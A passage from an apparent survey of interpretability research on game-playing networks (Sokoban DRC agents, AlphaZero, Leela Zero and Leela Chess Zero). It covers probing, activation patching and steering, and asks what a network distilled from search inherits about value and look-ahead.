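### What recurrence makes possible

A path of 20 squares requires about 20 extensions. The DRC network performs them all by reusing the same few kernels, and it saves the unfinished path between moves. Its three layers run for three ticks per move, which gives it nine layers of computation, and five thinking steps add another 45. A feed-forward network would need a separate copy of the extension rule in each layer that used it, so the compression argument is stronger for recurrent networks.

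Plans can exist without recurrence, though. Taufeeque and colleagues and Bush and colleagues both report evidence of plans inside feed-forward networks trained on Sokoban. After the same amount of training, Taufeeque and colleagues' feed-forward network solved 97.9% of ordinary test levels and their DRC network solved 99.3%. The gap was much wider on medium-difficulty levels (59.4% versus 76.6%), even though the feed-forward network had more than twice as many parameters.

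The feed-forward network can't improve a plan by waiting, because a second pass over the same board repeats the first. AlphaZero's policy network has the same limitation. Even if it can look a few moves ahead, it probably has few layers left for abandoning a line of play and trying another.

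## Probing chess and Go networks for value and other concepts

AlphaZero's network is a more direct test of what distillation passes on than the Sokoban actors, because its policy learned from a search rather than from rewards. Probes can recover a good deal about the state of a game from this network, including much of a conventional chess program's evaluation. But the value head learned to predict results through the same trunk that researchers probed, so the value information they found may come from that training and play no part in the choice of moves.

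### Reading chess concepts from AlphaZero

McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero on chess four times from different random starting weights and compared the networks' replies to the Ruy Lopez, a common opening. Two networks put about 90% probability on one defense, and the other two put nearly as much on another, although there is no major difference between the two defenses in chess theory. A strong preference therefore needn't reflect a large difference in value, which is one reason to examine the networks' activations.

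McGrath and colleagues took positions from 100,000 human games and calculated many concepts for each one, including the total score and its components from Stockfish 8's evaluation function and 116 concepts of their own, such as whether a piece is pinned. They then fitted a separate linear probe for each concept at each of the 20 blocks in their network's trunk, and at many points in the network's training. Each probe learned from up to 100,000 positions and had to rely on a small share of the block's 16,384 activations.

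They scored numerical concepts by r², which is 0 for a probe that always predicts the average and 1 for a perfect one. Besides the baseline that used the raw board as input, they ran a second control in which they trained the probe to predict random numbers assigned to the positions. If the probe could fit random numbers, its fit to a real concept would not be evidence that the network represents that concept.

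| Concept | What the probes found in the trained network |
|---|---|
| Stockfish's total score | r² above 0.75 after 10 blocks |
| Checks and possible queen captures | Accuracy rises over the early blocks |
| Whether the opponent threatens checkmate | Accuracy rises throughout the trunk |
| Overall threats, difference in piece counts | Accuracy peaks early, then falls sharply |
| Number of pawns on the same color squares as a bishop | Accuracy is low everywhere |

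Most of this information appeared early in a training run of a million steps. The probes could barely predict Stockfish's score until about step 16,000, but their accuracy passed 0.75 by step 64,000 and leveled off around step 128,000. Between steps 25,000 and 60,000, the policy went from spreading its probability almost evenly over the opening moves to favoring standard ones. The overlap in timing doesn't show that the policy had started to use an evaluation, because both heads were learning from the same improving games.

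Stockfish's score also differs from value as AlphaZero defines it. The score comes from a hand-written formula that rates a position as it stands, and Stockfish relies on its search to work out what happens next. The probe's largest errors suggest that AlphaZero's network encodes something closer to the expected result. In all 12 extreme cases where the probe favored White more than Stockfish did, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's formula can leave out such a capture because the search will examine it. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through an exchange, and it then has to rely on the network's estimate.

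The result for checkmate threats also suggests that the network looks ahead to the opponent's next move. McGrath and colleagues attribute this to the policy loss, which indirectly trains the policy to predict the consequences of its moves. But the value loss also trained the network, and a value head that missed an immediate checkmate would make large errors, so either loss could have produced this look-ahead.

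Some concepts fade in later blocks, so a probe on the last layer can miss information the network used earlier. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the network either discards these concepts after using them or re-encodes them in a form that a linear probe can't read. Probes can read Stockfish's score halfway through the trunk, so the remaining ten blocks could use similar information to compare moves, but the probes can't show whether they do.

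### Concepts that separate good lines from bad ones

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for concepts that chess players had not already named. They ran AlphaZero's search from a position and compared its preferred line of play with lines that had a clearly lower value estimate, fewer visits, or both. They then looked for a vector v that satisfies

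v · z(preferred) ≥ v · z(rejected)

at each step along the lines, where z stands for the activations of one layer. Among the vectors that satisfy this condition, their method favors those with few nonzero entries.

Only 2.4% of the concept vectors passed a test of whether another network could learn the concept. The researchers took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the final version's move in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating a concept, trained it to imitate the final policy in some of those positions, and tested it on the rest. A second filter removed 27% of the remaining concepts because they weren't distinctive of AlphaZero's games compared with human games. About 17 of every 1,000 candidates would survive both filters.

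Four grandmasters, including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, then tried to learn some of the remaining concepts. They solved puzzles that illustrated each concept, studied AlphaZero's calculations for those puzzles, and finally attempted new ones. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
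| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

All four grandmasters improved, but each attempted only 12 or 16 puzzles per stage. Based on the percentages, their combined score rose from 13 out of 52 to 24, and the fourth grandmaster solved one more puzzle than before. No comparison group studied unrelated AlphaZero puzzles, so the grandmasters may have learned AlphaZero's general style instead of particular concepts. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the puzzles varied in difficulty.

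The shared trunk is also a problem for the way they found the vectors. They chose many of the rejected lines for their low value estimates, so a vector that only tracked the value head's output would tend to satisfy the condition. The test with the earlier network is more informative about the policy, because that network learned only from the final policy's move probabilities. It improved more on new examples of a concept than a network trained on random positions did. The policy's choices in these positions therefore follow patterns that carry over to new positions, but the patterns may or may not involve estimates of the result.

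*Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (Poupart, 2024) applied a similar comparison to Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modeled on AlphaZero. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns, without labels, to express activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary. Poupart trained one on activations from the starting position paired with activations from a later position in either the preferred or a rejected line. Training pushed one group of features to be the same for both lines and another group to be active in only one of them.

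As a check, Poupart trained a linear classifier to tell from the features whether a position came from a preferred line. With all the features, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.58. Guessing would score about 0.5 if the two kinds of position were equally common. The features intended to distinguish the lines scored 0.57 alone, and those intended to be the same for both scored 0.54, though the paper's text and table disagree about which set scored higher. Some features looked meaningful, including one that seemed to respond to rook threats, but Poupart selected these examples by hand. As a group, the features reveal little about why the search prefers one line to another.

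### How Leela Zero reads ladders

*Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* (2023) goes beyond probing and changes the activations of Leela Zero, an open-source replication of AlphaGo Zero. It focuses on ladders, particularly ladder breakers, the distant stones that can decide a ladder's outcome.

The researchers used activation patching to identify a very small part of the network that determines how it evaluates ladders. A single channel was overwhelmingly important for detecting ladder breakers. This channel appears about as early in the network as it could, since each convolutional layer combines information only from neighboring points, and information about a distant stone therefore takes several layers to reach the ladder.

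Whether a player should start a ladder depends on how a long forced sequence will end. The channel therefore carries information about the outcome of a particular plan, and the patching shows that this information affects the network's output. This is closer to using the objective than anything the chess probes show. However, the channel might implement a rule like "don't start a ladder if an enemy stone is in its path", which a player could follow without estimating who will win.

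A commenter on the post describes another weakness consistent with such rules. People have found positions in which Leela Zero fails to recognize that a large group of stones is one move from capture. The commenter thinks the network has learned many overlapping heuristics that almost always work, instead of a general method for counting a group's free points.

Other Go networks encode ladders much less clearly. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu et al., 2024) tested how well two networks recognized ladders. A purely convolutional network reached 59% accuracy, and one that also had transformer layers reached 80%, where guessing would give 50%. Both networks learned from games between strong human players, so the result is not direct evidence about distillation from search. It does show that a probe can fail because of a network's architecture, even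 if the training data contains the relevant information.

*Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* also locates information about the value of the board in Leela Zero. The researchers inferred from the value head's weights that the trunk stores this information in checkerboard patterns. The policy head may or may not use these patterns.

### Training a network without the value loss

The most direct way to remove the confound is to train a network of the same design on the search's visit shares alone, then probe it for value. Suppose a value probe scored 0.40 on the raw board, 0.65 on the policy-only network and 0.80 on the usual network with two heads (these numbers are invented). Imitating the search would then be enough to produce 0.25 of the 0.40 improvement. If the policy-only network instead scored 0.40, the same as the raw board, the value information in ordinary AlphaZero networks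 would probably come from the value loss.

Researchers have trained suitable networks, including Anthony and colleagues' first Hex networks and the AlphaGo Zero team's separate policy networks. But those experiments compared the networks' accuracy and playing strength without examining what their activations contained.

The nearest result comes from the same commenter on the Leela Zero post, who had once trained a smaller Go network only to predict the next move in human games, never on the result or the score. Pictures of its activations showed a feature that closely resembled predicted territory, meaning which player will own each part of the board. Because territory decides Go games, adding up this feature would give a rough estimate of who is winning.

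This suggests that a network can learn the components of an evaluation just by predicting moves. The commenter thinks it may also help explain why AlphaGo Zero gained so much from merging its policy and value networks. But the evidence is informal, and human moves are a different training target from a search's visit shares. Training on either target rewards a network for anticipating good moves, so imitating a search could well produce a similar feature, but this would have to be tested separately.

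A policy-only network poses a practical problem because AlphaZero's search needs value estimates to produce the training targets. Engineers could use a separate value network, or keep the value head but stop its gradients from reaching the trunk. In the second design, the value head would act as a probe throughout training, because it could learn to extract value information that the policy loss had created in the trunk but couldn't add any.

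Visit shares reflect only the gaps in value between moves, so a policy-only network might compare moves well without encoding who is winning. Probes should therefore try to predict how much worse one move is than another, as well as who is winning. The policy's output probabilities already contain some information about these gaps, so a probe would have to predict them better than the probabilities do.

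### Probing inside the policy head

Researchers can also probe layers outside the shared trunk. Schut and colleagues tested their vectors on a layer inside the policy head, using several versions of Stockfish's total score. They measured how often a vector scored a position with a high Stockfish evaluation above one with a lower evaluation, a test on which random guessing would be right half the time.

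For one version of the score, the vector was right 60% of the time in the policy head, 70% in the last layer of the trunk and 40% in one layer of the value head. For another version, the figures were 80%, 80% and 90%. A layer that feeds AlphaZero's value estimate should contain plenty of information about who is winning, so the 40% figure suggests that the measurements are too noisy to support conclusions about a single concept. Averaged over all the Stockfish concepts, the vectors were right about as often in the policy head (77%) as in the trunk (76%).

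Even a precise measurement at this layer would do little to remove the confound. The layer is the first in the policy head and has as many activations as the last layer of the trunk, so it could pass on information that the value loss had put in the trunk. A useful control would attach an untrained policy head to the trained trunk and probe the same layer. If value were easier to read from the trained head than from the untrained one, the trained head would be selecting value information rather than just passing it on. That would make it more likely that the policy uses value, though only an intervention could confirm it.

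### Changing the value and watching the move

Schut and colleagues did intervene on the policy, but with vectors for strategic themes instead of value. They used a set of puzzles grouped by theme, such as placing a knight on a strong square or recapturing a piece. For each theme, they replaced the activations z with

(1 − α) z + αβ (|z|/|v|) v

where v is the theme's vector, |z| and |v| are the lengths of the two vectors, and α and β control the size of the change. They then checked whether the policy's most probable move solved the puzzle. Strengthening a theme could raise the number of its puzzles that the policy solved, and vectors that had done better in earlier tests helped more. They made these changes both in the trunk and inside the policy head.

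The effect suggests that the policy uses some of the information in these vectors. But the chosen β was only 0.01. If α is 0.5, the formula halves the original activations and adds a vector only 1% as long as what remains, so shrinking the activations might have contributed to the result. Comparing better and worse vectors partly controls for this, since the activations shrink equally in both cases. Random vectors of the same length would have been a stricter control. Large changes clearly hurt performance. In the policy head, raising β from 0.01 to 2 lowered the score on two sets of puzzles from about 59 to 40.

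The same method could test whether a policy uses value, but raising the value of the current position would be the wrong intervention. A policy that compares the estimated results of its moves should play the same move if every estimate rises equally. An unchanged move therefore wouldn't show whether the policy uses value, and a changed move would also be hard to interpret.

Researchers would instead have to lower the estimate for a single move, so they would need to find where the network represents the result of each move separately, if it does so at all. In a convolutional network, they could look at the activations for the squares that the move affects. McGrath and colleagues considered changing activations in this way but warned that it might push the network into states it does not normally enter, where its later computations would make no sense. The change would therefore have to be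 small.

None of these studies altered a value estimate and measured the effect on the policy's move. The ladder experiment comes closest, because the channel it identifies reflects how a particular sequence will end. Researchers have gone further with future moves, which are easier to locate because each one involves particular squares. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) examines future moves in Leela Chess Zero's policy network.

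## Look-ahead inside the Leela chess network

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues tested whether Leela Chess Zero's network represents moves it might play later in a game, and whether interfering with those representations changes its immediate choice. They ran the network without search, so it had to choose each move in a single pass.

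### One token per square

The network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. It treats each of the board's 64 squares as a token, much as a language model treats words, and stores 768 numbers for each. In every layer, 24 attention heads move information between squares. Each head computes 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights, one for each pair of squares, which determine how much information one square receives from another. After the last layer, the policy head scores each move using only the activations at the square the piece leaves (the source) and the square where it lands (the target). Because of this design, Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network might also store information about later moves on those moves' squares.

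As Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) explain in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Leela's training follows AlphaZero's, and its policy and value heads share all 15 layers. This version of the network learned from searches guided by an earlier network, so it is a clear case of distillation. It was trained to predict the share of search visits each candidate move received and the result of the game, and these targets don't specify any later move. If the network represents later moves, it must have learned to do so because this helped it predict the targets.

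### Choosing puzzles and altering them

Jenner and colleagues didn't expect the network to look ahead in every position, so they selected positions that are hard to play by simple rules. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move and a known best line of at least three moves (counting each player's turn as one move). To filter out the easy ones, they used a much weaker Leela network with only 390,000 parameters. They kept a puzzle only if the weak network gave each of the player's correct moves a probability of at most 10%, while the full network gave each at least 50%. The opponent's reply also had to be predictable, meaning that the weak network gave it a probability of at least 50%. About 22,500 puzzles remained.

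In one position, Black's king is in the corner on h8, behind a pawn on h7, and White controls the king's escape square, g8.

1. White moves a knight to g6, giving check.
2. Black's only reply is to capture the knight with the h7 pawn, which opens the line of squares in front of the king.
3. White moves a rook from d4 to h4 and delivers checkmate along that line.

The first move gives away a knight, so it makes sense only because of the third.

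Activation patching needs a second position to copy from. For each puzzle, the researchers generated a few hundred altered versions by adding a pawn, removing a pawn or moving another piece. They kept those in which the full network's probability for the original best move fell below 10% but the weak network's preference for it barely fell. They then chose the version that changed the weak network's move probabilities least. In the example, the altered square is h6. A piece there would block the rook's attack on the king, but this affects a network's choice of move only if the network accounts for the rook's later move.

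### The three results

In their first experiment, Jenner and colleagues copied the activations of one square in one layer from the altered position into the original. They measured the effect by the fall in the log odds of the correct move, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the move's probability. In the example, the square with the largest effect in an early layer is h6, where the two positions differ. In the middle layers it is h4, where the rook will land two moves later, and in the late layers it is g6, the target of the knight move. The information that something blocks the rook therefore seems to reach the rook's future square before it affects the choice of the knight move.

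The same pattern holds on average across the puzzles. In layer 10, patching the third move's target square lowered the log odds by 1.88, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. As a control, the researchers took the largest effect in each puzzle from any of the 61 squares other than the altered one and the targets of the first and third moves. These effects averaged 0.55, enough to reduce 50% to about 37%.

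The second set of experiments examined how this information travels. One attention head, the 12th in layer 12, had a much larger average effect than any other. In 29.8% of the puzzles, its largest weight carried information from the third move's target to the first move's target. Setting this one weight to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, a much larger effect than zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together. But the effect was smaller in most puzzles, so the network must often pass on the information in other ways or do without it.

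Other heads connect squares according to how a particular piece moves. Of the network's 360 heads, Jenner and colleagues identified 22 that connect squares a knight's move apart, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. In puzzles with a best line longer than three moves, they blocked information from leaving the third move's target square through the heads for the piece that would land there. They left the connection to that piece's source square intact, so the network could still represent the move but could not use these heads to represent what the piece would do after landing. This lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or blocking a random square, had little effect.

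The third experiment used a probe to identify the target square of the third move. The probe scores each square by combining the activations there with those at the first move's target square. Using activations after layer 12, it identified the correct square 92% of the time. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on a network with random weights, so its accuracy depended on what the network had learned. But the 92% applies only to puzzles that the network solves and in which the opponent's reply is easy to predict. In ordinary positions, the best move two turns ahead often depends on what the opponent does.

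### Longer lines and alternative lines

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Diogo Cruz extended these experiments to the fifth and seventh moves, which are the player's third and fourth. Patching the fifth move's target square affected the first move in most types of puzzle. Patching the seventh move's target square had only a small effect, and a probe for the seventh move did only slightly better on the trained network than on a random one. Cruz concludes that seven moves is near the limit of the network's look-ahead.

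The attention head that stood out in the earlier work also carries information directly from the fifth move's target square to the first move's, and to a small extent from the seventh move's. Using one head for several distances may reduce the duplication that looking ahead would otherwise require in a feed-forward network.

The size of the effect depends heavily on the type of position. Cruz sorted the puzzles by which moves land on the same square and found a similar ordering for the third and fifth moves.

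| Relation between a player's move, the reply and the player's next move | Effect of patching the next move's target |
|---|---|
| The reply lands on the square the player has just moved to, usually as a capture | Strong |
| All three moves land on different squares | Moderate |
| The player's next move lands on the same square as the reply | Weak |

The puzzle with the knight sacrifice belongs to the first type, as do 83% of the puzzles that Jenner and colleagues selected, up from 47% before filtering. Their average results therefore mostly reflect sacrifices. The effects were generally much weaker in the remaining puzzles. There, setting the important head's single weight to zero even had less effect than removing its other weights, which suggests that the head has a different function in those positions. Cruz also found that this head matters more when the line ends in checkmate, and that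 another head in the same layer is more active when the line ends without checkmate.

Neither study found a strong direct effect from patching the squares of the opponent's moves. This is surprising, because a search has to account for the opponent's replies. The network does represent these moves, since Cruz could decode them from its activations with probes. Jenner and colleagues suggest that patching may have had little effect because they chose puzzles with obvious replies, or because hiding the opponent's best reply doesn't make the player's first move look worse.

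To test whether the network looks ahead along more than one line, Cruz searched for puzzles in which it gave two first moves a probability of at least 30% each and predicted the continuations of both lines with high confidence. Only about 600 of more than 4 million puzzles met all the conditions. Patching the third move's target square in one line often raised the probability of the first move in the other. The important head appeared to process the two lines separately.

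This is good evidence that the network represents two lines at once, but weaker evidence that it compares them. A policy's probabilities must add up to 1. If two moves have 50% each and patching lowers the logit of one by 1, the other rises to 73%, even if no part of the network compares the lines.

In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) found a similar separation in a newer Leela network. They broke its computation into many small features and suppressed these one at a time to see which supported each candidate move. The features behind different candidates formed largely parallel pathways. The network may therefore compare moves mainly at the output, where the policy head turns separate scores into probabilities.

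### Calculation or tactical patterns

In a 2024 post that shares the paper's title, Jenner discusses the results with a commenter who doubts that they show look-ahead. The commenter thinks the network may have learned to recognize patterns that span several moves. For example, it could learn that a knight move to g6 is often good when the king is on h8, White controls g8 and a rook can reach the h-file. With more training, it could learn exceptions, such as a black bishop on d2 that can return to h6 and block the mate, or a black knight on g2 that guards h4. Such a network would also need information about h4, so patching that square would change its choice even though it never works through the moves.

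The two kinds of network would behave differently in unfamiliar positions. If no training game had contained the blocking bishop, a network that relied on the pattern would still play the knight move. A network that followed the line and examined the final position could detect the block from what it had learned about how bishops move in general.

Jenner replied that there is a continuous range between memorizing a pattern for specific squares and running a fully general algorithm. For example, a network might learn that a bishop can block a rook's checkmate on one square, on one file, or anywhere on the board. Jenner placed Leela somewhere in the middle and said the best evidence was that the network uses the same attention heads in a wide variety of positions. The commenter answered that calculation is a different process from applying even a very general pattern.

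The commenter also proposed training a network to predict both the best move and whether the position contains a forced checkmate, with one tactical pattern removed from the checkmate examples only. A network that follows the moves it predicts and examines the final position should still recognize checkmates that use the missing pattern, while one that matches patterns should not. Jenner expected the network to succeed if the missing pattern was narrow but was less sure about a broad one. He added that success was more likely if the two predictions shared most of their computation. The result could therefore be hard to interpret in a network like Leela, where the policy and value heads share the trunk.

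In Cruz's experiments, the network uses one head for the third, fifth and seventh moves, which suggests a reusable mechanism. But the results differ between checkmates and other lines, which suggests specialized mechanisms. Cruz acknowledges that the experiments can't distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching. When asking what a policy inherits from search, this distinction matters mainly in unfamiliar positions, where a general mechanism is more likely to keep producing moves that serve the search's objective.

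### How often the network looks ahead

The filtering kept only 2.5% of the puzzles, and even the full set contains far more tactical positions than ordinary games. Jenner says the mechanisms are much less common in random positions and that much of Leela's strength comes from good decisions in ordinary ones. The network may play most of its moves without this kind of look-ahead.

The filters selected positions that were difficult for a weak network and that Leela solved. They didn't test whether Leela represented future moves, so they weren't designed to guarantee a positive result. The researchers also say that they didn't tune the filters to improve their results. Sandmann and colleagues repeated the experiments on puzzles where the network doesn't play the winning move and found similar but somewhat smaller effects, so the look-ahead isn't limited to puzzles that the network solves.

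### Representing a line and evaluating it

The experiments on Leela provide good evidence that the network represents future moves, but it is less clear whether it evaluates the positions those moves lead to. AlphaZero's search does both, but a network can represent a future move without estimating how good the resulting position would be.

The patching experiment comes close to testing this. In the example, a piece on h6 leaves all three moves legal but prevents the last one from being checkmate. Copying the activations at h4 from the altered position makes the network less likely to play the knight move, so its choice depends on something related to whether the line works. But the copy includes everything the network stores at h4. Those activations could include an estimate of the result, the fact that a rook there would attack the king, or only how likely the rook is to move there. Changing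 any of these could lower the probability of the knight move.

Solving the puzzles also doesn't require estimating how good each line is. Each puzzle has a single winning move, so the network could succeed with a signal that only indicates whether a line works, similar to the path strengths in the Sokoban network. That signal wouldn't be enough to choose between a line that wins a queen and one that wins a rook.

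In an appendix, Jenner and colleagues repeated the patching and ablation experiments with the value head's predicted chance of winning as the measure, and found similar effects. This is some evidence that information about the future line contributes to the network's estimate of the result. But the policy head may use the same information without using that estimate. For example, it may raise the score of the knight move when a rook can safely give checkmate on h4. Because the two heads share a trunk, the experiments also don't show whether the network learned to look ahead by imitating the search or by predicting results.

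Lin, Jin and colleagues found explicit value features in the newer network. One tends to be active across the whole board when the network's predicted value is above 0.8, and another when it is below −0.8. Both features describe the current position as a whole, not the result of each move.

In the post, Jenner distinguishes look-ahead along a single line from search, which compares several. A network could look ahead without searching if it followed one promising line and, when that line failed, fell back on a move that looks safe. Jenner strongly suspects that Leela does sometimes compare lines, but thinks it could do so without representing the goal of winning anywhere. He adds that one couldn't tell from the results whether the network was "trying" to win or pursuing some other objective that usually leads to winning.

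In at least some tactical positions, Leela's network reproduces part of the search's computation, including moves that weren't in its training labels, and this computation affects which move it chooses. The findings therefore rule out the simplest account of distillation, in which the network learns only which move to play in which kind of position. They don't show that the network inherited the search's objective, because it may represent these lines of play without estimating their value.

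Puzzles with two clear lines, like those Cruz collected, would allow a more direct test. Researchers could change only what the player wins at the end of one line, for example by replacing a queen with a rook, and copy the affected activations into the network's run on the original position. If the policy chooses by estimated value, the first move of that line should become less likely, and replacing the queen with a pawn should have a larger effect. Researchers should also check that a probe still decodes the same future moves after each patch, to confirm that the patch changed the line's value and not the line itself.

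## Winning moves the Leela network computes but does not play

Sandmann and colleagues found thousands of chess puzzles in which earlier layers of Leela's network favor the winning move but its output favors another. A search guided by the same network finds the winning move in nearly all of these puzzles, so they show where a distilled policy departs from the search it learned to imitate. They first posted the work in August 2025 as *Iterative Inference in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* and have since revised and retitled it.

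### Reading a move from every layer

Leela's policy head normally takes the output of the last of the network's 15 layers as its input. The logit lens, a technique from research on language models, applies that head to the output of an earlier layer instead. This shows which move the network would choose if the later layers contributed nothing.

Leela's design complicates this, because every layer also rescales the activations it passes on. Sandmann and colleagues therefore keep the later layers' rescaling but remove everything else those layers would add before the activations reach the end of the network. Their method has no trained parts. A decoder trained to predict the network's final move from its middle layers would tend to hide the disagreements they were looking for.

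The policies read out this way can play whole games. In a tournament, the policy from layer 6 rated 997 Elo, layer 11 1117, layer 13 1670 and the full network 2268. Layer 13 is the second to last (numbering starts at 0), so the final layer alone adds about 600 points.

A puzzle counts as "forgotten" if the correct first move is the most probable one at some earlier layer but not at the output. In one example, Black can force checkmate by capturing on f1 with the queen. This move has a probability of 88% at layer 12, 31% at layer 13 and 6% at the output, where retreating the queen to c8 is more probable.

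The researchers collected these cases by filtering the Lichess puzzles much as Jenner and colleagues had. They also required the full network to give each of the player's later moves a probability above 50% once the earlier moves had been played. This left 8,648 forgotten puzzles, and 23,601 solved ones for comparison. In 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, the solution involves a sacrifice, meaning the player's material balance falls below its starting level at some point in the line.

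Forgotten puzzles are less common without this filtering. The network solves 88.6% of a general set of 10,000 puzzles, and the paper's figures imply that roughly 450 of the others are forgotten.

### Whether the earlier layers calculate the solution

The look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues found also occurs in forgotten puzzles. In 85.9% of the 5,597 puzzles tested, patching the target square of the player's next move (the third move of the line) affected the first move more than 95% of similar patches to random squares did. A probe identified the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles.

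Sandmann and colleagues then examined 2,068 puzzles in which look-ahead was present and the correct move still ranked first at layer 13. They cut the single connection in layer 12 that carries information from the third move's target square to the first move's. The correct move then lost first place in 29.9% of these puzzles, compared with 9.8% when they instead cut all the other connections in the same attention head. Also cutting a second connection, in a head identified in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, raised the rate to 44.4%.

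These percentages are lower bounds, since the information can take other routes. But they leave open the possibility that many of the earlier layers' correct answers come from a tendency to favor aggressive moves. In 98.3% of forgotten puzzles, the solution begins with a capture, a check or a sacrifice, so this tendency will sometimes be enough to produce the right move.

The queen example shows signs of both. Layer 0 already gives 46% to the winning capture and 24% to another queen capture, which loses. This is too early for the network to have worked through the line. The two captures still have 60% and 23% at layer 11, but they move to 88% and 3% at layer 12, which contains the most important look-ahead head. The early preference looks like a general bias toward queen captures, while the later change separates the winning capture from the losing one.

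### The search and the value head prefer another move

The policy might prefer the wrong move because the search it was trained to imitate also chose that move. To check this, Sandmann and colleagues ran Leela's self-play search on every puzzle with its original training settings. On forgotten puzzles, the search put an average of 93.1% of its visits on the solution, and the solution was the most-visited move in 99.4% of these puzzles.

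They also ran the value head on the positions after different moves, and it rated the position after the solution higher in 97.0% of forgotten puzzles. In the example, the value head gives Black a 99.8% chance of winning after the queen capture and 0.3% after the retreat that the policy ranks higher.

| | Forgotten puzzles | Solved puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Search target's average share for the solution | 93.1% | 95.3% |
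| Policy's median probability for the solution, final layer | 15.9% | 79.5% |
| Policy's median probability for the solution, layer 13 | 26.2% | 46.9% |
| Value head's average chance of winning, puzzle position | 21.6% | 63.0% |
| Value head's average chance of winning, after the solution | 75.6% | 88.6% |

The policy's training loss would therefore have penalized its choices in these puzzles. By that loss, layer 13 is closer than the output to the search target in 77.5% of forgotten puzzles but only 7.3% of solved ones. Part of this contrast is a selection effect, because any other version of the policy will look better on puzzles chosen for the output's failures. The comparison with the search doesn't have this problem, since the target could have agreed with the output but almost never did.

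The search succeeds because it runs the network on the position after the solution move, where the win is usually clear. The training settings make the search try every legal move at least once, so even a move with a low prior gets an evaluation. In most of the 49 puzzles where the target misses the solution, the value head misjudges the position that the solution leads to, and the search abandons the move.

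### Why the value head also misses the win

At the puzzle position itself, the value head doesn't predict a win either. Its average estimate for forgotten puzzles is a 21.6% chance of winning, 42.1% of drawing and 36.3% of losing. The two heads therefore disagree only when the value head evaluates the position one move later, which the policy head isn't given.

Sandmann and colleagues explain the low estimate by the moves the policy would play. For any policy π, the value of a position is the average value of the positions its moves lead to:

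V(position) = Σ π(move) · V(position after the move)

All values are from the point of view of the player to move in the original position. In forgotten puzzles, the policy gives the solution an average probability of 16.9%, and the chance of winning after it is about 75.7%, so the solution contributes 12.8 percentage points. The other moves together contribute about 10 points. The total of 23.0% is close to the value head's direct estimate of 21.6%. For solved puzzles, the same calculation gives 70.4%, against a direct estimate of 63.0%. The value head's estimate for a forgotten puzzle is therefore roughly what one would expect if the policy chose the next move.

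However, Leela learned values from games in which the search chose the moves. A player who followed the search target would play the solution about 93% of the time and would have around a 70% chance of winning. If such positions had been common in training, the value head should have learned to rate them much higher than 21.6%. Because the two heads share a trunk, a shared blind spot better explains why the value head agrees with the policy.

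This limits what forgotten puzzles can show about inheritance. They show that the policy failed to inherit the search's choice in these positions, but not that it had a high estimate of the winning move and disregarded it, because the only estimate anyone has read from the same forward pass is also low. A policy that chooses by an internal estimate would make the same mistakes if the last layers lowered that estimate. Applying the value head to the output of layer 12 or 13, as was done with the policy head, might show whether this happens.

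### A habit of safe play

The researchers attribute the lost solutions to the network's learned general preferences for safe moves, which they call safety priors. To measure these, they applied Stockfish 8's formulas for king safety and threats to 10,000 positions from games between chess programs. They calculated how much each layer's policy would change each quantity on average. If a layer gave 70% probability to a move that improved king safety by 10 points and 30% to one that reduced it by 20, its preference for king safety would be 7 − 6 = +1.

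Earlier layers favor moves that create threats and expose the opponent's king, while later layers increasingly favor moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats. In 68.3% of forgotten puzzles, the output replaces the solution with a quiet move.

Sandmann and colleagues tested whether this shift causes the mistakes by changing the activations. They calculated the direction in which a small change would most increase the network's preference for a concept, averaged it over ordinary game positions, and added a multiple of it to the activations at all 64 squares. A negative multiple reduces the preference.

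The best setting, applied at layer 13, reduced the weight on limiting the opponent's threats. On the general set, the network then solved 519 puzzles it had missed before and missed 129 it had solved, which raised its success rate from 88.6% to about 92.5%. The researchers then tested the same setting on the forgotten puzzles, leaving out the 53 that also appear in the general set, and the network solved 71.7% of the rest.

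The change is large, about half the length of a typical activation, so the controls matter. Random directions with the same choice of strengths helped much less. The researchers also repeated the selection 200 times, choosing the concept, layer and strength on one half of the general set and testing them on the other. The chosen concept was safety-related every time.

Safety terms might merely stand in for types of move, such as captures and checks. Concepts that better distinguish these types tend to work better for steering, with a correlation of 0.45 for recovering forgotten puzzles. But all four safety concepts worked better than this relationship predicts, although the safety of the player's own king was only slightly above the prediction and helped only in the last layers.

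The steering results are good evidence that a preference for caution keeps the network from playing many of these solutions, but weaker evidence that steering restores solutions the network had already worked out. The same setting solved 62.4% of the forgotten puzzles, but it also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved. A bolder network will find more sacrifices in a collection full of winning ones, whether or not it has calculated them.

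Most sacrifices lose in real games, so caution is usually sensible, and the final layer makes the network much stronger overall. Sandmann and colleagues conclude that the network learned a preference that suits its training positions but carries over to others where it is wrong. On this account, the policy learned something that usually accompanied the search's choices and applies it even where the search would choose differently, much as the CoinRun agents kept moving to the right after the coin had moved.

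### Limited capacity

A single forward pass may be too short to confirm that a sacrifice works. The value head rates most of these positions as winning only after the move is on the board, and the policy can't check a move by playing it first. These solutions may therefore be like the sacrifice in the earlier invented example. The network gave that move 20% because it couldn't distinguish positions where it would work from those where it wouldn't, and it gives these solutions a median of 15.9%.

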